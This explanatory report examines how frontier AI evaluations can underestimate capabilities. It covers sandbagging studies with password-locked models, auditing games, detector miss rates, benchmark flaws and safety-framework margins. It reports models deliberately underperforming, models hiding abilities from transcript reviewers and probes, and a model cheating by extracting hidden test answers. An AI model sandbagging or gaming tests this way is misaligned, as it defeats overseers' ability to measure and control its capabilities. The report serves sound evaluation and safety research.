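There is also some evidence that models are inclined to underperform on purpose. *Option-Order Randomisation* notes that Meinke and colleagues saw some frontier models do so strategically in 2024 without being instructed to, although Taylor and colleagues point out that such experiments use specially crafted scenarios. Together, these findings suggest that sandbagging is unlikely in any particular test, but that the chance is not negligible. A developer could reasonably rely on that for a minor decision, but it would be weak support for a rule-out claim about a mass-casualty weapons threshold.

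### Can evaluators detect it?

Researchers test detection methods on model organisms, which are models built to underperform. The usual kind is the password-locked model, which Greenblatt and colleagues introduced in 2024. It gives strong answers if the prompt contains a password, and otherwise answers like a much weaker model. The researchers know the password, so they can measure the hidden ability and check whether a method finds it.

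Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, turned this into a game between two teams. A red team of three or four people prepared five models under code names. Two were password-locked and three were honest, though two of the honest ones had odd habits, such as switching languages mid-reasoning. A blue team of similar size had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests. It could read transcripts, try new prompts and use probes, which are detectors trained on a model's internal activity. In a second phase, it had another 80 hours and could also fine-tune the models. The blue team got a model right if it put the chance of sandbagging at 90% or more for a sandbagger, or at 50% or less for an honest model.

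| Model | What it really was | Blue team's estimate, phase one | Blue team's estimate, phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on a hacking test only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team got one model right in phase one and two in phase two. After phase one, it was confident that Cedar was the only model fit for release. (The extreme figures probably owe something to the rules, which rewarded confident answers.)

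Much of the blue team's error came from how it interpreted gains from prompting. It expected better prompts to improve a sandbagger more than an honest model, but some honest models improved as much or more, even with prompts unrelated to the task. The team also misjudged Yew, a copy of its small trusted reference model, padded so that it looked larger. Because the team expected more from a larger model, it mistook Yew's ordinary weakness for sandbagging.

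Probes did better and correctly identified Cedar. But they also falsely flagged other models, and the team couldn't establish what the probes were detecting, so it gave their results little weight. The game showed that a model can be made to underperform without leaving signs that readers of its transcripts will find.

*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried a method from forensic neuropsychology, where clinicians use multiple-choice questions to catch people who fake an impairment. On 100 questions with four options each, somebody who knows nothing will get about 25 right. A score of 10 would be very unlikely by chance, so a person who gets it almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. When told to underperform, the small language models in the experiment favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding correct answers. This leaves the score near chance if the correct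 answers are evenly spread across positions. A more basic weakness in capability evaluations is that the method would miss a model that deliberately scores 50% to stay below a cutoff of 60%. That score is far above chance, but the underperformance still changes the finding.

### Can training remove it?

Fine-tuning, which gave the blue team its best results in phase two, is directly relevant to Redwood Research's second route. That route can fail if there are too few training examples, the training tasks differ from the test, or whoever supplies or grades the answers is weaker than the model.

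The number of examples needed has been the smallest of these problems. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, Greenblatt and colleagues often recovered most of the hidden ability by fine-tuning on a single good demonstration. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. On a toy task, small models taught to hide the ability from the start of training needed two to four times as much data as models taught to hide it later, but this was still not much. Redwood Research suggests, plausibly, that few examples are enough because "do not sandbag" is a simple rule.

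Taylor and colleagues got the same result. One demonstration of a correct solution, written by a stronger model, recovered all of Cedar's hidden performance on the tests where the blue team tried it. The blue team ran out of time to do this for Oak on the hacking test, but later analysis showed that a single demonstration would have raised Oak's score there by about 35 points. As Taylor and colleagues note, *The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter and colleagues, also found that a few examples were enough for password-locked models.

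Differences between the training tasks and the test are more serious. Redwood Research imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks who trains on five, chosen at random, and tests on the other five. If the model sandbags only on collusion, and collusion is among the test tasks, the training won't correct it. Oak showed a similar problem in practice. Training it on a set of reasoning problems raised its score on that set by 7 points but didn't raise its hacking score. Cedar sandbagged on a much wider range of tasks, and training it on a science question raised its hacking score by 17 points. Training the models to stop refusing requests recovered none of the hidden performance in either. That method had worked in *The Elicitation Game*, and Taylor and colleagues suggest this may be because earlier researchers used training examples much closer to the test.

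An evaluator who is worried about hacking therefore has to train the model on some hacking tasks, then score it on others it hasn't seen. This is practical where somebody can write a correct solution, but it may not be for open-ended work such as research, where even a good judge may struggle to describe the best answer.

Redwood Research expects weak teachers and graders to become a severe problem only when models are far better than people, because a person can take a week to produce or check something that a model does in five minutes. But a model may work in ways that no human demonstration would teach it. When Greenblatt and colleagues used demonstrations from a weaker model, the locked model became better than its teacher but often stayed well below its own full ability. They thought this result weakened the conclusions from a 2024 evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on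 demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

In 2026, Ryd and colleagues studied this problem directly, as The Decoder reported in *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb*. They trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to give plausible wrong answers to problems in olympiad mathematics, science and programming up to 90% of the time. A blue team then tried to restore the model's ability with much weaker models as supervisors. It used supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning, which has the model make its own attempts and rewards those the supervisor rates highly.

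Fine-tuning on answers from GPT-4o-mini recovered 85% to 94% of the model's performance. With the much weaker Llama 3.1-8B as the teacher, the figure for mathematics fell to 40%. Ten human-verified answers were enough to recover 83% to 99%. Reinforcement learning alone almost always failed, because the model learned to write wrong answers that convinced the supervisor. Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning worked best and recovered 88% to 99%, even with the weakest supervisor.

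Recovering 88% of a model's true score can still leave a material error. If the true score on the hacking test were 65% and training recovered 88% of that, the model would score about 57%, below the 60% cutoff. The evaluator would clear a model whose true score is above the cutoff, even after doing everything the study recommends.

The result also depends on the model being unable to tell training from deployment. When Ryd and colleagues let it tell the difference, recovery with the weakest supervisor fell from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science. Since the newest models are the best at recognising tests, this condition will probably become harder to meet.

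A large advantage of training over detection is that the evaluator doesn't need to know why the score rose. Taylor and colleagues found that a single demonstration sometimes improved honest models too. Baobab, for example, gained 10 points on a set of graduate-level science questions, and the blue team continued to suspect it. That is a false alarm when the aim is to detect sandbagging, but a 10-point gain matters equally to a threshold finding whether the model was hiding the ability or evaluators had failed to elicit it fully. Taylor and colleagues recommend that, for now, developers train away any possible sandbagging without waiting to prove it.

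Some gains from training need to be discounted. Models trained on one winning game of tic-tac-toe then scored close to 100%, because the opponent always made the same moves and the models could repeat that game. Even Oak's 35-point gain is hard to interpret, since the password raised its hacking score by only 13 points. The training must also have improved the model in some other way, so the size of a gain doesn't measure how much the model was hiding.

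The cause still matters, because if a developer confirms that a model sandbagged on one test, every other low score from that model becomes suspect.

### What artificial sandbaggers can show

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that researchers built to underperform. If a method misses an ability in one of these models, that is good evidence against relying on the method, since a model that sandbags for its own reasons could presumably hide an ability in the same way. A success is weaker evidence in the method's favor, because the method might work only on models built to underperform.

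Deliberate underperformance may be harder to overcome in practice than in these experiments. A password-locked model follows a simple rule trained into it, whereas a model that hides an ability for its own reasons may decide case by case and adapt when evaluators try something new. Greenblatt and colleagues also point out that their models had special training in the hidden skill, which may have made it easier to recover. The models that Ryd and colleagues used had only narrow training in sandbagging, on short, single-step tasks.

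A model that has to work out when and how to underperform may do some of that reasoning in writing, where a monitor can read it. Cedar and Oak didn't need to reason about it at all, and Taylor and colleagues accept that this may have made the two models harder to catch than one that started sandbagging by accident.

Redwood Research's answer is to test elicitation methods on many kinds of artificial sandbagger. If training works on all of them, as the argument about simple rules predicts, it matters less whether any of them closely resembles a real one. So far the variety is small, and both sandbaggers in the final auditing game came from the same Llama model.

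### What is a clean result worth?

Suppose an evaluator runs a sandbagging detector on a model and it finds nothing. The probability of a hidden gap then falls by the same rule as when a second team finds no improvement. How far it falls depends mainly on the detector's miss rate, the share of real sandbaggers that it fails to flag:

*odds after a clean result = odds before × miss rate / (1 − false-alarm rate)*

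Suppose the detector wrongly flags 5% of honest models, and the evaluator initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is hiding enough ability to change the finding.

| Miss rate | Chance of a material hidden gap after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 5.0% |
| 50% | 11.6% |
| 80% | 17.4% |
| 95% | 20.0% |

A clean result barely changes the estimate if the miss rate is 80% or more. The miss rate has to be 20% or lower if the developer's tolerance is 5%, and below about 4% if the tolerance is 1%.

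In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) had AI models review transcripts that METR's staff had labelled by hand. With false alarms held to 5%, the best AI reviewers caught about 80% of the sandbagging.

That rate applies to single transcripts, and an evaluator usually has many. In 100 attempts at a test, the reviewer will flag about five by an honest model and about 80 by a model that sandbags every time. The two models are easy to tell apart if the reviewer's misses are random, but they may not be. Most of the sandbagging in this data came from models instructed to sabotage the task, and a reviewer that recognises this kind could miss another kind in all 100 transcripts.

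The auditing games are a reason to take that seriously. In a trial round with simpler models, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers by reading transcripts and raised no false alarms. Using the same approach on the harder models in the final round, the team cleared Cedar and suspected all three honest models. An evaluator should therefore average the miss rate over the kinds of sandbagging that seem plausible. Suppose two kinds are equally likely, and the detector misses one 20% of the time and the other 90% of the time. The average miss rate is then 55%, and a clean result lowers the chance of a material gap only from 20% to about 13%.

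Small experiments can't establish that a sandbagging detector has a low miss rate. The detector would have to catch at least 14 sandbagging models in a row for us to be 95% confident that its miss rate is below 20%, and at least 74 in a row for the same confidence that it is below 4%. Taylor and colleagues built four sandbaggers over their two games, and they say they can't give statistical guarantees.

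A flag needs to be interpreted as carefully as a clean result. If the detector catches 80% of sandbaggers and wrongly flags 5% of honest models, a flag raises a 20% chance of a hidden gap to 80%, but a 2% chance to only about 25%. A flag is reason enough to withhold a finding of "below the threshold" and train the model on the task, but it doesn't prove sandbagging.

Training and retesting also has a miss rate, the chance that a model hiding a material amount of ability still scores below the cutoff afterwards. That chance appears to be low for a password-locked model trained on a good demonstration from the test itself. Nobody has measured it for a model that recognises that the training is meant to uncover hidden ability, but the experiment by Ryd and colleagues suggests it could be high.

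## Which known measurement errors would have changed a finding?

Evaluators can't measure an elicitation gap they haven't found, but they have disclosed other errors and estimated their size at least roughly. Whether such an error is material depends on how far correcting it moves the result, how close the result was to the threshold, and whether the finding relied on that result.

### One model with three time horizons

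METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks in June 2026 to estimate its 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had run in the same harness. In one task, it put code that exposed information about the hidden tests into its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

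METR (2026) normally marks a cheating attempt as a failure. For Sol, it also calculated the horizon with those attempts counted as successes and with them left out. METR faced a similar choice in November 2025 with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but the scoring mattered much less there. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| How METR scored cheating | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.6 Sol |
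|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard method) | 2.7 hours (1.3 to 5.8) | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Left out | Not reported | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| As a success | 3.8 hours (upper limit 10) | Over 270 hours |

None of these methods is clearly right for Sol. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, so counting the attempt as a success overstates its ability. Counting it as a failure may understate its ability, because the model might have been able to do the task without cheating. Leaving the attempts out left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that were most informative.

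The results differ so much because Sol was near the limit of what the suite can measure. The suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, according to METR (2026), and none over 30 hours. A horizon of 71 or 270 hours therefore comes from extending a curve far beyond the longest task, and where the curve goes depends on a handful of attempts.

METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. METR based this on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which both suggested that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models.

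On that reasoning the error was immaterial, despite its size, because METR would have reached the same finding with any of the three figures. The error would have been material if METR had relied on the time horizon. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had projected how far OpenAI's models might improve over the next six months and taken a time horizon of 20 hours as an upper bound. It judged that even 20 hours fell short of what its two threat scenarios would require. In one, AI speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, and in the other, an AI system keeps itself running outside human control.

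METR had not argued that anything above 20 hours was safe, though it never said that danger starts there. Sol's 11.3 hours is below 20, but the upper part of the range around it is above 20, as are the 71 and 270 hour figures. If METR had used only this comparison, the scoring of the cheating could have changed its finding from "below" to "undetermined".

In March 2026 the leading model on METR's suite, Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours. In its November report, METR compared its results with two growth rates, a doubling every seven months and a doubling every four. At those rates the leading model would have reached about 17 to 21 hours by late June. Reaching 270 hours would have taken a doubling about every three weeks. By this rough check, the trend is good evidence against 270 hours and fair evidence against 71, but it doesn't show whether Sol was above or below 20. One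 model could also have broken the trend, as METR acknowledged in November.

METR's finding is probably still correct, because fully automating AI research takes much more than a long time horizon. METR had observed that agents do worse in messy real-world work than on its tasks. Some could solve hour-long coding problems but made catastrophic mistakes when asked to stock a vending machine. Still, an evaluator could get firmer evidence by closing the loopholes that Sol exploited and rerunning those tasks. METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions also affects how often models cheat, so clearer instructions might reduce cheating.

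### Smaller errors, further from the line

In its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, METR checked known errors against its conclusion. The original horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes. An AI monitor searched 385 attempts for cheating and flagged 27, of which METR's staff confirmed 14. Counting those 14 as successes raised the horizon to about 3 hours 48 minutes. Staff also read failed attempts and identified seven tasks that were unclear or needed tools the agent didn't have. Excluding those tasks raised the original horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes.

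METR then made both changes together and got about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an upper limit of 17.4 hours. Adding the two separate gains would have given only about 4 hours 35 minutes, so the combined calculation was worth doing. The two changes nearly doubled the estimate, but METR still considered the result "far from concerning". Because the estimate was so far from the level that would cause concern, even a large percentage error did not change the finding.

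In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake of its own. Its model of success rates, which METR (2026) explains in detail, can be written as

*odds of success = (h / t)^β*

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon (the value of *t* at which the chance of success is 50%), and *β* sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR finds the values of *h* and *β* that best fit the results, but its software also included a penalty on large values of *β*, which made every curve slightly too shallow.

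A shallower curve drops to 50% at a longer task length. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks, which is odds of four to one. If the slope *β* is 1, its horizon is 8 hours. If *β* is 0.9, its horizon is about 9.3 hours. The distortion was largest for strong models, whose 50% point is near or beyond the longest tasks. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

METR doesn't connect the mistake with any threshold finding. The mistake made strong models look more capable than they were, so correcting it could only strengthen a finding that one of them was below a threshold. The mistake would have been material if a developer had restricted a model because of the inflated figure. If horizons double every four months, a 20% reduction sets the trend back by less than six weeks.

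Legitimate analysis choices had larger effects than the 20% error. Some of METR's tasks are public, and excluding them cut Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon from about 12 hours to 7.2. METR suspects that this drop is mostly chance, because the excluded tasks included a few on which the model did well. The confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction. An evaluator who corrected the 20% error and then treated the new figure as exact would have missed most of the uncertainty. In January, a main contributor to METR's time-horizon paper had already warned that many people overstate the precision of these measurements (METR, 2026).

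### Benchmarks with faulty problems

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems based on real bug reports, with hidden tests that check whether the model's fix works. It was a standard measure of coding ability until February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, such as tests that required a function name not given in the problem.

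The error affects about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, so a model with no inside knowledge could hardly score above 84%. Progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, presumably in part because so little was left to gain.

But another fault raised the scores. All the frontier models that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts, so the models had seen this material in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Suppose a model solves 400 of the 500 problems, including 31 of the 82 flawed ones. Its official score is 80%, but it has solved 369 of the 418 sound problems, or 88%. Even the 88% may be too high, because the model may have memorised some of those answers too, so the corrected score is unknown.

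OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An AI-assisted review identified 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and human engineers identified 249. The best models had still reached 80.3%, which would be impossible if a model failed every broken task. Some tasks instead had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

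OpenAI links these tests to its Preparedness Framework only in general terms. It calls tracking and forecasting autonomous software engineering an important part of the framework, and says benchmark results inform its deployment and safety decisions. Neither audit identifies a threshold finding that relied on the scores.

METR's November report cited SWE-bench Verified as one of several reasons for thinking that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was only a modest improvement on earlier models, which also made sandbagging seem less likely. Three months later, OpenAI's audit showed that this evidence was weak, because a large jump in ability can look small on a test where scores can't go much above 84%. The error was probably not material, since METR also had its own tasks and impressions. It would matter more in a case like Sol's, where the main measurement had failed and METR needed other benchmarks to show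 that the model was not far ahead. If those benchmarks also have low ceilings, their agreement is much less reassuring.

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, had errors in an even larger share of its problems. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. By June the figure was 42%. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose for all models and that their ranking stayed much the same. Epoch doesn't mention any safety framework that used the old scores, and advanced mathematics isn't one of the dangerous capabilities for which developers usually set thresholds.

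A stable ranking is reassuring if you want to know which model is best, but not if you are comparing a score with a cutoff. If faulty problems lower every model's score by ten points, the order doesn't change, but any model whose correct score is less than ten points above the cutoff will fall below it and be wrongly cleared.

An evaluator can avoid some of this danger by comparing the new model with an older one. When METR removed the seven faulty tasks, the horizons of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5 both rose by about 28%, so its claim that the newer model was a modest improvement still held. The comparison protects against errors that affect both models equally, but it doesn't help if the older model was more dangerous than people thought, or if the fault lowers the stronger model's score more.

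### Anthropic's missing techniques

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it adopted in 2023. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic acknowledged that standard techniques might have drawn "slightly better" performance from its models in some evaluations. Its two examples were chain-of-thought, in which a model reasons step by step before answering, and best-of-N, in which a model makes several attempts and the best one is used.

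Anthropic was blunter in a passage preserved in the *Provision record* of ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' policies. It wrote that some evaluations "lacked some basic elicitation techniques". In one domain, it also had not explicitly designed its evaluations to establish the policy's sixfold scaling buffer, a margin for further growth in the models.

Anthropic thought the risk was minimal because its results still showed the models sufficiently far from the thresholds. This is the right kind of argument, since it compares the possible gap with the models' distance from the thresholds. But the announcement gives no figure for either, so readers can't check it.

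The effect of leaving out best-of-N depends on how often the model succeeds on a single attempt. If it solves a task on 20% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, ten attempts will include at least one success 89% of the time. If it succeeds only 1% of the time, that figure is just under 10%. A developer would have had good reason to expect a small gap if its models almost never succeeded, but not if they succeeded now and then. Anthropic's belief was plausible for the models of 2024, but its announcement doesn't show that the belief was correct.

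Anthropic's later practice is more thorough, as its evaluation of Claude Opus 4 showed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that since early 2026 the company's policy has also required a Risk Report every three to six months, which assesses the overall risk from its models as well as evaluation results. We can't tell from these improvements how large the elicitation gap was in 2024.

### How close any of these errors came to being material

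None of these cases is a documented reversal, in which someone published a threshold finding, corrected an error, and then moved the model to the other side of the threshold. These cases are only a selection, and a systematic search of system cards and risk reports from 2025 and 2026 might find a reversal.

The case closest to a changed finding is GPT-Rosalind-6, which reached OpenAI's indicative cutoff on a biology test only when refusals counted as correct answers. A single test score is not a threshold finding, but the 6.7 points this scoring added mattered more than whether Sol's time horizon was 11 or 270 hours, because METR had already decided not to rely on that measurement.

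Disregarding a bad measurement makes the error harmless only if the remaining evidence would be enough by itself, and the evaluator has to judge that evidence as strictly as if the measurement had never existed. If METR had used a time horizon of 11.3 hours as evidence that Sol was safe, and then set the measurement aside when somebody pointed out the 270, its finding would have lost some support.

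METR's modelling mistake and the leaked SWE-bench solutions both made models look more capable than they were, and either could have led a developer to restrict a model needlessly. No such case is known, perhaps because few people look for this kind of error once a model is restricted and the developer can defend the restriction as caution.

### Errors that never become public

The known errors are not a fair sample of all errors, partly because of how people look for them. METR searched for broken tasks only among failed attempts, and called this a highly biased procedure. OpenAI checked SWE-bench Verified problems that o3 had trouble solving. Both searches are good at finding correct work that the grader rejected, but will mostly miss tasks that a model passed without deserving to.

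A material error that is corrected before publication may leave little trace in the public record. On 12 November 2025, a day after telling METR which version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was final, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally run its evaluations again. METR's published results for the final version date from after that warning. METR gives no earlier figures for comparison, so an outsider can't tell whether the bug would have changed the finding.

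Disclosure is also selective. Admitting to a material error could mean admitting that the developer released a dangerous model with weak protections, while admitting to an error that changed nothing does the developer little harm and may even make it look conscientious. Outside evaluators are only partly free of this problem. METR tested both OpenAI models under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the reports. METR says it understood the approval as a check for confidential material and did not change its conclusions because of it, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information.

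The errors that matter most for a rule-out claim are also the hardest to find. A broken test eventually rejects an answer that an engineer can see is correct, but an untried elicitation technique leaves no such evidence. When a model sandbags well, its failures look like ordinary ones.

The absence of a known reversal is therefore weak evidence that findings are reliable. Suppose developers have issued 100 findings, five were materially wrong, and each error had an independent 20% chance of becoming public. The chance that none of the five errors would be known is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If each had a 10% chance of becoming public, it would be about 59%. Evaluators could learn more by having a fresh team repeat randomly chosen past evaluations with better elicitation. The share of findings that changed would then depend much less on who had been suspicious or willing to admit a mistake.

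## How do safety frameworks and rules leave room for error?

Repeating past evaluations would show how often findings are wrong, but a developer has to decide what to do with a new model long before anyone repeats its tests. It can allow for an unknown elicitation gap by keeping a safety margin below the threshold, acting at an earlier warning level, or treating the model as over the threshold whenever it can't rule that out.

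### Margins, warning levels and precaution

In the worked example's hacking test, the cutoff is 60% and the model scores 45%. A developer that keeps a safety margin, or guard band, of 20 points clears only models that score below 40%, so it restricts this one. If it sets a warning level at 40% instead, the model stays available while the developer brings in a second team, raises the token budget and starts preparing safeguards. A precautionary developer applies the safeguards at once, because it can't show that the elicitation gap is smaller than 15 points.

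The margin and the warning level fail in the same circumstances. Both miss a model that scores 38% but could reach 62%, because its gap is larger than the 20 points allowed. But a false alarm from a warning level leads to a few weeks of extra work instead of months of restricted access, so the developer can more easily set that level lower.

A warning level is also meant to give the developer time, and an elicitation gap uses up some of that time. Suppose scores rise by 5 points a month as the developer trains new versions. With no gap, the model crosses the 40% warning level four months before it can reach 60%. With a gap of 15 points, it can already reach 55% when the warning comes, and the developer has one month left.

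Precaution doesn't require an estimate of the elicitation gap, so it still works when nobody can defend one. But the safeguards have to be ready, and somebody has to bear their cost.

### What the EU Code requires

The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on companies that develop the most advanced general-purpose models. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for them to show that they comply. Independent experts prepared the code, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The Commission could begin enforcing the duties on 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

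Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, deal with margins in Measure 4.1 of the Safety and Security chapter. A developer must define measurable tiers of risk based on what models can do, including at least one tier that its model hasn't reached. It must then decide whether the risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin". The margin has to allow for uncertainty about the following:

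- the sources of risk, for example because the model may become more capable after the assessment;
- the assessment itself, including under-elicitation and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments";
- the safeguards, which people may get round or switch off.

Measure 4.1 doesn't say how large the margin should be or how to calculate it. The chapter does give numbers for other things, suggesting at least 20 business days for most evaluations and describing one class of attacker as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with up to €1 million. A margin fixed in points would make little sense across different tests, but the measure could have set a maximum chance of wrongly clearing a model.

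The reference to historical accuracy is the most promising part, because it would base the margin on evidence. Suppose a developer knew how far each of 19 comparable assessments had fallen short, and made its margin as wide as the largest shortfall. If the next assessment is similar to the earlier ones, the chance that its gap is larger than all 19 is 5%. With nine past assessments, the chance is 10%. Building such a record would be difficult, because the developer would have to retest old models with better methods, and would still find only a lower limit on each gap. Gaps can also grow between generations of models, as AISI found when newer models began to benefit from much larger token budgets.

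The Code also has something like a warning level. Under Measure 4.2, a developer must act when the risk is unacceptable or when it can reasonably foresee that the risk soon will be. The developer's framework must also estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached so far.

Appendix 3 requires developers to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation techniques to minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, such as sandbagging. Examples include more computing time, better tools and harnesses, prompt engineering and fine-tuning. The effort must at least match what the attackers in the risk scenario could manage, and the test conditions must match how people are expected to use the model. Evaluators should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers who can find bugs and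 refusals that lower the score.

For misuse by humans, matching the attackers gives a developer a reasonably clear target. But when a model acts on its own, the developer has no attacker to match, and the instruction to minimise the risk of sandbagging doesn't specify how low that risk has to be.

One exemption weakens these requirements by letting developers skip the outside evaluators they normally need if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference on quick benchmarks, and the developer must leave a wide enough margin for measurement errors. However, the reference can be a model released before the Code was published, if the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. As with OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o3, an underestimate of the reference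 model can carry over to the new one.

### How Anthropic's buffer became a judgement

Anthropic once had a numerical margin for error. Under its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a model that passed its evaluation was meant to be at least a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the threshold. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in how efficiently developers use it.

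A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which computing power and efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, a sixfold buffer lasts about ten months, or about five if progress doubles in speed. The buffer equals about 8 or 23 test points at the same two rates used for compute-equivalent gains (10 or 30 points per tenfold increase).

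Anthropic could not make the buffer work because its techniques could not give confident predictions about it, according to an October 2024 explanation in its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). The company had instead relied on observation and rough predictions, which it thought posed little risk while capabilities improved smoothly, though it said quantitative predictions might become necessary later. A later edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to deploy a model under its ordinary safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

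Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect in July. It now describes capability thresholds and recommends that developers who reach them make a "strong argument" that the risk is under control. Any allowance for weak elicitation has to be part of that argument. Anthropic intends these recommendations for the whole industry and doesn't commit to following all of them on its own. Its own plans are separate and include regular Risk Reports.

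Two of the new thresholds depend less on test scores. The threshold for misaligned AI applies once it is "plausible" that a system could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Evaluators don't have to demonstrate the ability, so weak elicitation is less likely to keep a model below the threshold. However, Anthropic expects the first safety arguments at this level to rely heavily on the model's limited capabilities, and an elicitation gap could undermine those arguments.

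Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation is a plausible cause. Observing a doubling requires no elicitation, but by then the ability is already in use. Anthropic says it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements, which would serve as warning levels.

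Anthropic has also acted before a model crossed a threshold. In February 2026 it found that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the AI research threshold in its policy at the time, but said that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed it was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it wanted. It therefore published a report on the model's sabotage risks, and has committed to doing the same for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. That policy would have required a similar analysis, covering misalignment risks and how Anthropic had reduced them, for a model that crossed the threshold.

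### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind compare

In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Reaching the framework's "High" level is also a warning that "Critical" may be next.

OpenAI has applied both levels cautiously in cybersecurity. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* of February 2026 treated that model as "High" as a precaution, the first time OpenAI had done so for a launch in that field. On 7 August, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached "Critical". The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI called Astra its first model at the "Critical" cyber level. OpenAI began a limited release of the model two days later.

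In this case, OpenAI gained about three and a half weeks by acting as a precaution. If it had waited until it was ready to call the model "Critical", internal work might have continued under weaker controls during that time. The warning level gave it almost seven months, the time between the precautionary "High" rating for GPT-5.3-Codex and the "Critical" rating for Astra.

Google DeepMind's framework has become less specific, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Under version 2.0, accelerating AI research to twice its 2020–2024 rate, for example, would cross a threshold. Version 3.0 refers only to substantial acceleration from historical rates. Version 2.0 also had two hacking thresholds with quantitative benchmarks, which version 3.0 merged into one.

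Version 3.0 also allows Google DeepMind to justify a deployment on the grounds that it adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose. This comparison can hide an elicitation gap that all the companies share, and a company that relies on the comparison has little reason to look for abilities its evaluations missed.

### When precaution makes an underestimate immaterial

If a developer treats a model as over a threshold, the safeguards for that threshold apply regardless of what the test missed. If somebody later finds an elicitation gap of 20 points for the model that scored 45%, the safeguards don't change. The correction would still matter if the developer had recorded its finding as "undetermined", or if it wanted to lift the safeguards later.

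Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before it knew whether the model needed them. Under its current policy, it plans to maintain or improve them. If Anthropic moderately underestimated how much a model with those protections could help a novice, the error would probably not change what Anthropic does.

Treating a model as if it had crossed a threshold is enough of a precaution only if the model hasn't also crossed the next one. If the hacking test had a second cutoff at 80%, with stricter safeguards, a gap of 40 points would put the model over that one too. The safeguards for the 60% cutoff would then be too weak. That is why OpenAI still had to ask whether Astra was "Critical", even though it was already used to treating models as "High".

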